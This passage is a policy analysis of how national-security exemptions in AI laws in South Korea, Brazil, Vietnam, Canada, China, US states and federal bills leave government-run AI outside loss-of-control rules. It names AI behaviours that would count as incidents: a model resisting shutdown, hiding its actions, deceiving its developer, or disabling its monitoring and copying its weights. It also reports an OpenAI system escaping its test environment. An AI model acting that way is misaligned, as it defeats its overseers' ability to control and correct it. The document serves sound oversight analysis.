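National laws outside the EU exempt security work in different ways. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. Like the EU's exclusion, this one depends on purpose, but on a literal reading it is narrower because both development and use must be solely for defence or security. A commercial chatbot adapted by the South Korean army would fail this test because it was not developed solely for defence. In the EU, exclusive use for defence is enough. The South Korean act leaves the choice of exempt systems to a presidential decree, so the government can change them without returning to the National Assembly.

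Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, has a similar double test but mentions only national defence. An intelligence service could not rely on the exemption unless it described its work as defence. Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, goes further and exempts activities that serve only defence, security or state cryptography. "Security" is a wide term in Vietnam, where a single ministry runs both the ordinary police and the state-security service. Whether the law covers routine policing therefore depends mostly on the word "only".

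Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, based its exemptions on the agency involved rather than the system's purpose. It excluded federal government institutions in general, and any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, the signals-intelligence agency. The cabinet could have added other departments by regulation. This test is easier to apply than one based on purpose, since outsiders can usually find out who controls a project more easily than what it is for. It is also much broader, and would have exempted a welfare ministry's systems and the defence department's payroll software as well as its weapons.

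China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies and others that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures therefore do not need to mention the army to exclude a model that runs on a closed military network. They also exclude a company's unreleased model, however powerful it is. The Central Military Commission makes its own regulations for the armed forces and does not publish all of them.

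The same system can be exempt under one of these tests and covered under another. Suppose a defence ministry buys a commercial model and uses it to sort intelligence reports. Canada's bill would have exempted this use because the ministry was in charge of it, while Vietnam's law would exempt it because of what the ministry was doing. China's measures would not cover the internal use, but they would cover the company's public version of the model. South Korea's act might still apply, because the company built the model for general use.

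A test based on release does least to control a model that escapes its operators, because misalignment can become dangerous during training or internal use, before anyone has decided whether to release the model. A purpose test is no better for a model that a government trains purely for military use, but it keeps a company's unreleased civilian model within the law.

### What the exemptions take away

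A national-security exemption matters only if the general law imposes rules that would otherwise apply. A 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues suggests that most countries have few binding rules on advanced models. The sample consists of the EU and countries that host no developer of frontier models. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model.

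Existing prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. An exemption from such a prohibition lets a security agency use AI in ways that others may not, which creates a risk of misuse. But it removes few duties to check whether the agency's models are under control, because the law rarely imposes such duties on anyone. South Korea is a partial exception, since its act requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

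None of these countries hosts a frontier developer, so their security services will mostly buy or adapt models from abroad. Whether those services benefit from civilian safety rules then depends on where developers apply the safeguards. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments about the EU's influence on foreign markets. One is that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and supply full documentation only where the law requires it. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would cost too much. Both arguments could be true for an exempt buyer, which would get the safer model without the documents that explain its weaknesses.

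The Atlantic Council recommends that defence bodies adopt civilian safety and assurance tools and align their technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible, mainly to save money and make systems work together. A defence ministry could do this voluntarily even if it is exempt from AI rules, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had.

Schwab and colleagues worked from primary legal and regulatory texts and recorded a confirmed absence of a rule as a finding. This method suits civilian law, which governments have to publish if they expect people to obey it. It works badly for security agencies, because a country with strict classified rules for military AI looks the same in the public record as a country with none. A lack of published rules is therefore weak evidence that an agency has none, but the possibility of secret rules gives outsiders no reason to trust the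 agency. A government could easily resolve the doubt by publishing the existence and general content of its rules while keeping the technical annexes secret.

### The United Nations

The UN also separates civilian from military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess research on the technology's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other participants. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain. The panel can report on problems that military and civilian models share, such as behaving differently when they detect a test, because the underlying research is the same. It has no mandate to study how armed forces use the models. In December 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI other than autonomous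 weapons, without creating a body to follow the subject.

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had prepared "elements for an instrument". Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on those elements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, which the campaigners blame for years of stalemate.

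Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also stresses the missing mandate. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since the parties have agreed to draft an instrument but not to make it binding. Even a binding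 protocol would apply only to the countries that accepted it.

The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons would come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the AI convention. But the talks concern weapons that use sensor data to select and attack targets without human input. They do not cover a general-purpose model that writes software for a defence ministry or searches its intelligence files, even if that model gained access to other military networks without permission.

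## US state frontier-AI laws and the AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so the most detailed US rules come from the states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of its wording. The main duties in all three laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk", and all three exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion applies to every federal agency, not only the military and intelligence services.

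The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". A government agency that runs the model is a user, so the definition would describe a government's loss of control quite well if it did not exclude risks that come from the agency's lawful activities.

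### When the clause entered the law

SB 53 did not contain the exclusion when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved the bill by ten votes to none. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, lists the exclusion among exemptions added since that vote "to address opposition concerns". The analysis covers the text of 5 September, so legislators must have added the exclusion by then. Since the first vote, they had also removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

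It is unclear who wanted the federal exclusion. The analysis quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complain about trade secrets, penalties, whistleblower rules and the state's ability to keep sensitive reports safe, but do not ask for special treatment of federal agencies.

New York adopted the clause when it rewrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in 2025. A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January replaced the act's main article with one that takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change as an alignment with California. The governor signed the bill on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.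 The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same clause.

### The duties that depend on "catastrophic risk"

The safety framework that a large frontier developer must publish, its risk summaries for each new model and its regular reports on internal use all deal with catastrophic risk, so none of them has to cover risks from lawful federal activity. A company that sells a model to both the government and the public must still assess the risks it poses in private hands, and much of that work will apply to federal users too. The exclusion therefore matters most for a version built for one agency.

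Two of California's four kinds of critical safety incident also depend on the term "catastrophic risk". One is harm from such a risk materialising, and the other is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The remaining two, loss of control and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), count only if someone dies or is injured. If a model hid its actions from its developer during lawful federal work and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it.

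Whistleblowers also lose some protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thought an agency's lawful use of her company's model was dangerous could not rely on this provision. California's general whistleblower law would not help her much either, since it protects reports of illegal conduct.

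A state attorney general might argue that an escaped model's attack is not an "activity of the federal government." The agency that operated it would reply that the exclusion covers risks "from" its activity, and that this risk came from running the model, which it was entitled to do. The agency's reading fits the wording better, but the attorney general's has some merit, because the government no longer directs a model that has escaped its control.

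California's SB 53 has a further exemption that New York did not copy. It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to tell anyone outside the department about failures on a classified network, the company could argue that it need not report even a fatal loss of control to California. A federal agency can thus create its own exemptions through contracts that the public may never see.

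New York and Illinois exclude government agencies more directly than SB 53 does. Under all three laws, only a "person" can be a frontier developer. SB 53 leaves the word undefined, but New York and Illinois define it with a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". New York also exempts both universities doing academic AI research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium partly funded by the state, so its law covers neither that state-backed project nor a secret federal one.

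Illinois does the most to subject companies to outside checks. From January 2028, the engrossed text requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the company may protect national security by requiring the review to take place on its premises and by restricting notes and copies. Inspectors could examine a federal agency's models under much the same conditions, but Illinois cannot send inspectors to a federal agency.

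### Limits on state power over federal agencies

The US Constitution would have stopped the states from regulating federal agencies even if their legislators had wanted to. Its Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or control the federal government's operations unless Congress allows it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court ruled that Maryland could not convict a post office driver for lacking a state driving licence. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it ruled that Kentucky could not make army bases and other federal installations obtain state air-pollution permits, although Congress had told federal facilities to meet state air standards. The Court required clear consent from Congress, which Congress gave in 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act.

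This immunity protects contractors less than agencies. A state may generally apply its laws to a company that sells to the federal government, as long as those laws do not conflict with federal law or treat the government or its suppliers worse than others. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), for example, the Court allowed the state to require labels on liquor that suppliers shipped to military bases. But in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Court said that a state may not directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even if a private company operates it, unless Congress clearly authorizes the regulation.

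The exclusion therefore gives up little enforceable state power over agencies, but more over companies. California could probably have required a developer to assess the risks of federal customers using its model, on the same terms as for its other customers. Federal secrecy law would have limited what the developer could report, but would not have prevented it from doing the assessment. Rules that bind the agencies themselves would have to come from Congress or the executive branch.

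### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. As a federal statute, it would not be subject to the limits on the states, but its definitions leave out nearly all the AI the government might run for itself.

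A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The threshold doesn't depend on what the developer actually paid, so a model that a government trained on its own supercomputer could qualify.

A "covered entity" must operate the technology or a system that contains it, offer the technology to third parties through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, but the bill counts only revenue from the covered technology. Read literally, the bill could leave out a company's newest model in its first year on sale, because the model earned nothing the year before. A regulator would probably try to avoid this result by treating successive models as one technology.

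The bill separately exempts any entity that operates a covered technology, or makes it available, for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". Governments, and perhaps a few very well-funded institutes, are the organisations most likely to train but not sell a system that takes 100 million dollars' worth of computing, although the wording seems meant to protect researchers and hobbyists.

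The bill's definition of a "covered incident" is much closer than California's to the technical idea of loss of control. Even if no one is hurt, it covers a system that sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws before others do.

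Covered entities would have to maintain the technical means to stop a system from processing requests, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security may determine that a covered incident has occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm its compliance. Homeland Security then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress. The secretary cannot issue an order based only on a credible risk of an incident,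 although Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on such a risk.

Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. Defying an order costs up to $20 million a day, while a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

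### A federal laboratory that sells nothing

Suppose the Department of Energy trains a model at one of its laboratories with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have cost 300 million dollars on a commercial cloud. Its staff use the model for weapons research and to defend federal networks. Other agencies can use it for free through an interface.

| Measure | Does it cover the model? | Does it cover the laboratory? |
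|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Unclear as a frontier developer, because "person" is undefined; not as a large one, because it has no revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if someone develops or runs it in New York | No, because a "person" must be nongovernmental |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No, because a "person" must be nongovernmental |
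| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, above 100 million dollars of computing | No, because it has no revenue and its use is non-commercial |

Suppose a federal laboratory's model disables part of its monitoring and copies its weights to another federal machine. If a company's commercial model did this, the Kill Switch Act would require the company to report it, and the secretary could order a shutdown. The laboratory does not have to report it, and the secretary has no power to stop the model. The bill also does not require the laboratory to have a means of shutting the model down, though it may well have one under the department's own rules.

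It is less clear whether these laws cover a laboratory run by a contractor, as at Lawrence Livermore in California, Brookhaven in New York and Argonne in Illinois. The contractor is nongovernmental and may have wealthy affiliates, so it could technically qualify as a large frontier developer under state law. A state that tried to enforce its rules would still face the exclusion for federal activity and, more importantly, the *Goodyear Atomic* ruling. The Kill Switch Act would probably not apply either, because the contractor would have to earn $500 million from the model itself.

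### A company that supplies the Pentagon

Suppose a company earns several billion dollars a year from a model it offers to the public. The Pentagon uses the model on the company's servers and also keeps a copy on its own classified machines. The company is a covered entity, and the bill has no exception for its military customers.

If the public version resists an instruction to shut down, the secretary can order the company to stop running it. The company can do so on its own servers, which would cut off the Pentagon's hosted service along with everyone else's. The bill does not require the secretary to consult the Pentagon first. However, the secretary is to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and an order must be proportionate, so the secretary might spare the military service.

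The classified copy would probably keep running. Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and would rely on the company to carry out the order. But the company is unlikely to have access to the Pentagon's classified machines. It would have to notify the Pentagon of the order where practicable, but the Pentagon could keep running its copy. Both copies have the same weights, so both would have any tendency to resist shutdown that came from training.

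An incident that began on the classified network would be even harder to deal with. It would count as a covered incident, because the definition refers to the operator's intentions as well as the developer's. But the company must report only what it becomes aware of, and, as under California's law, the Pentagon has no duty to tell it. Even if Homeland Security found out through intelligence officials, it could send an order only to the company, which does not control the copy involved.

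The secretary could try to solve this by requiring every copy of a covered model to obey a remote shutdown command from its maker. The Pentagon would have good reason to refuse such a product, since an enemy who obtained the command could disable it during a war. It would be safer to require whoever runs a copy to be able to shut it down, and to report when it fails to obey. But that requirement would not apply to the Pentagon, which is not a covered entity because it earns no revenue from the model.

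### Redefining covered entities each year

The secretary must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Among other factors, the secretary is to consider the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A secretary could use this power to lower the revenue threshold and include a small defence contractor that sells a dangerous model to a single agency, or to raise the thresholds and release companies from the law.

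This power does not extend to the non-commercial exemption, because the clause that orders the annual update applies "except as provided" in the exemption, so the secretary could not remove it by rule. Covering a government laboratory would mean arguing that weapons research is commercial, which is hard when nobody buys the result. The bill leaves "entity" undefined and does not mention federal agencies among those it would bind. If a secretary did include another department, the president would presumably settle any dispute, since the heads of both departments would serve in the same cabinet.

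### Supporters, critics and prospects

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions and controlling transport, and that people must be able to stop a system that goes wrong. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that developers currently have no duty to maintain a working means of intervention. It cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. Moran says the bill would keep humans in control as AI advances. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the bill's supporters, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast.

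None of the statements in the announcement mentions systems that the government runs. This omission is surprising for ControlAI, because its US director, Connor Leahy, calls the bill a step towards addressing the risk that superintelligent AI causes human extinction, and that risk does not depend on who owns the system.

Lieu's office also says that the bill addresses the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI system that had escaped its test environment, but this is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. Lieu could reply that the system had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires,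 but the exclusion for "other structured testing" has no such condition. Even if Congress removed the revenue test, a government laboratory could likewise argue that the bill did not cover a breach that began during its internal testing.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The text on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so at least the drafting predates the disclosure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises more serious objections in the same article. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the power fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and more likely that officials would use it wrongly. He also expects companies to meet only the official standard instead of competing on safety.

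Thierer's point about speed is strong against the emergency order, which requires an official to find that an incident has already occurred and to consult two other officials. It does not apply to the duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, which a company could use without waiting for the federal government. The exemption for government systems strengthens his concern about misuse, because an administration could shut down a company's model for everyone else and keep running its own copy.

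In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. If that fails, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and they will control the House from January.

A rival bill could affect the state laws sooner. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but the revised text was still not out a week later. The bill as introduced would probably prevent a state from deleting the federal exclusion and requiring its companies to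 assess the risks of government use, because that would be a new obligation.

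## The rules the US government sets for its own military and intelligence AI

State laws and the AI Kill Switch Act leave federal agencies to govern themselves, and the agencies have rules for their own AI. Presidents, the White House budget office and department heads wrote nearly all of these rules, and their successors can rewrite them without asking Congress. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said at an Armed Services Committee hearing, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. She exaggerated in saying there are no guidelines, but she was close to right about the law.

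### National security systems

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets the rules for most government AI. Its memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 required agencies to test and monitor AI that could affect people's safety or rights. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact" AI and keeps several of the safeguards, including testing before deployment and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it.

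Neither memorandum applies to AI that forms part of a "national security system", a term Congress defines in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The term covers any information system, run by an agency or its contractor, that involves intelligence work, codebreaking or encryption for national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, except routine ones such as payroll and personnel management. Any system that an agency must protect as classified at all times also qualifies, whatever its function.

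M-25-21 therefore covers only some of the Pentagon's AI. It applies if one office uses a commercial model to draft job descriptions, but not if another uses it to sort intercepted messages. The last part of the definition depends on secrecy rather than purpose, so an agency that moves an AI tool onto a classified network will usually take it outside OMB's rules, even if the tool keeps doing the same work.

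Separate rules for national security systems can be as strict as the civilian ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires cybersecurity for these systems to equal or exceed the standard for other federal systems. For AI, NSPM-11 requires only that the rules be as consistent with the civilian ones as is "appropriate". The administration could have used the stricter wording in both memoranda.

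### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

In October 2024, the Biden administration set general rules for AI in national security systems in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion framework. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights or removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

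The framework allowed other, "high-impact" uses with safeguards. These included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to assess the risks of each use, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and keep an annual inventory. A chief AI officer could waive the safeguards in writing but could not waive the prohibitions. The framework did not require anyone to tell Congress about a waiver.

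Most of this concerned misuse. Apart from the nuclear rule, the framework came closest to addressing loss of control in its high-impact entry for malicious software that AI could rewrite without human oversight, with the risk that the software would spread by itself. NSM-25 also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test companies' models for dangerous autonomous behaviour. That testing was voluntary and covered the companies' models before public release, not what an agency later built from them.

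When NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, it also rescinded "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The repeal took effect when Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, but officials had until 3 September to write the replacement policy and its classified annex. It is unclear whether they met the deadline, and the government might never announce the annex. In the meantime, agencies had the broad principles of NSPM-11, the Constitution and their own internal directives.

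The text the White House published touches on loss of control. It defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is nearly a definition of alignment, and orders agencies to prioritise research on it. It also defines "AI incident response", which includes responding to unintentional malfunctions, but the unclassified text never uses the term again. So nobody has a published duty under the memorandum to report or investigate a model that misbehaves.

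NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without this rule, a supplier could switch off a system in wartime, but the rule also leaves the agency that relies on the model as the only body able to stop it.

Departments can be even more lenient with themselves. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive, which covers its intelligence units and national security systems as well as its ordinary work. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must first consult other officials and record the reasons. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*,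 Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected that the waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and never expires.

A waiver must still comply with the law and government-wide policy. For Homeland Security's ordinary AI, that policy includes M-25-21, which sets a real limit. For its national security systems, the relevant policy is the one NSPM-11 ordered, so the limit depends on how strict that policy turns out to be.

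### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's strictest AI rules apply to weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

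The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

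An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgment and limits the consequences of failure, and that there is a plan for testing. Before the military fields the weapon, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition decide whether it has passed realistic tests and whether operators have the training and controls to use it, including clear procedures for switching it off. If machine learning later changes how the weapon behaves, the department must test it again.

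Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are operator-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can also waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported, although the legal review remains compulsory.

The public learns little about how the department uses these powers. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress learns more, because the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the department to send the defence committees an annual report, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or exempted from review. An earlier act requires the department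 to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The department cannot waive these duties because they are set by statute.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* addresses a narrow form of loss of control, in which a weapon strikes the wrong target or goes on fighting when it should stop. Its limits on time and area, retesting rules and off-switch procedures would all help. But its scope section excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that recommends targets to an officer does not need senior review, because the officer makes the selection. An AI agent that breaks into an adversary's network does not need it either, though it is the most likely of these systems to resemble a model that escapes its operators, because it already has the tools and permission to enter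 other people's computers.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, whose writers include a specialist at the US Army War College, proposes a wider test. It would apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning, carries risks specific to machine learning and contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if the system only gives advice. One failure the paper describes is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The test would still not cover the cyber agent unless the agent's work involved lethal force.

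Analysts disagree about how much of the directive to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the kill chain, the process from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would need a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

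The new version that NSPM-11 ordered was due by early September 2026. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) was particularly worried about shorter testing and less room for human judgment. He warned that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). As with the governance policy, it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

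### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 left Directive 3000.09 in force but made it easier to bypass. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior reviews only after finding an urgent military need. On a literal reading of its waiver power, the strategy's Barrier Removal Board could waive them without such a finding. The annual report to Congress should still list any lethal autonomous weapon that skipped review this way, but it would not cover a waiver of testing for an intelligence tool or a planning agent.

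The strategy also ordered the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Before that, some companies had written their own limits into contracts. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon in February and March. Suppliers' terms of use are a poor substitute for public rules, but they were one of the few constraints on military AI that the military did not write.

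The strategy's flagship projects include a network of AI agents for battle management and decision support. These agents would mostly fall outside Directive 3000.09 because they advise people or manage information instead of firing weapons. The strategy does not require anyone to measure or report the risk that they are misaligned.

The best outside evidence on how the internal rules work comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress. In a report of 14 October 2026, it examined 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. It compared them with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 department memorandum, which include testing and real-time monitoring. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines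 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects is a small sample, the officials were describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage. Even so, the answers about monitoring are worrying, because monitoring is how an agency would notice if a model behaved differently in the field than in tests. The tenets are also only guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memorandum is "not a department instruction". The division that teaches staff about the tenets could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations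 to fix the understaffing and define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly.

A newer, stricter rule is a Pentagon instruction on software development, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction is probably aimed at bugs and security holes, but the same review could also catch a misaligned model that tried to weaken its own monitoring, if the reviewers understood the code and had time to read it.

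### Two bills with limits on military AI

Slotkin introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) on 17 March 2026. The bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". All other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to comply with Directive 3000.09 as it stood in January 2023. This would turn a policy that the department can rewrite into a fixed legal minimum.

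The secretary could waive only the limits on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time. He could not delegate the decision, and would have to certify to the defence committees that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained people doing the same job. Congress would receive notice within five days of a waiver for development or fielding, and again if the weapon's software or mission later changed substantially. The comparison with people is sensible but hard to apply, since the department may not have error rates for human operators in equivalent conditions.

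The bill contains little about loss of control outside weapons. An agent that managed supplies or searched intelligence files could deceive its operators without violating any of the three prohibitions.

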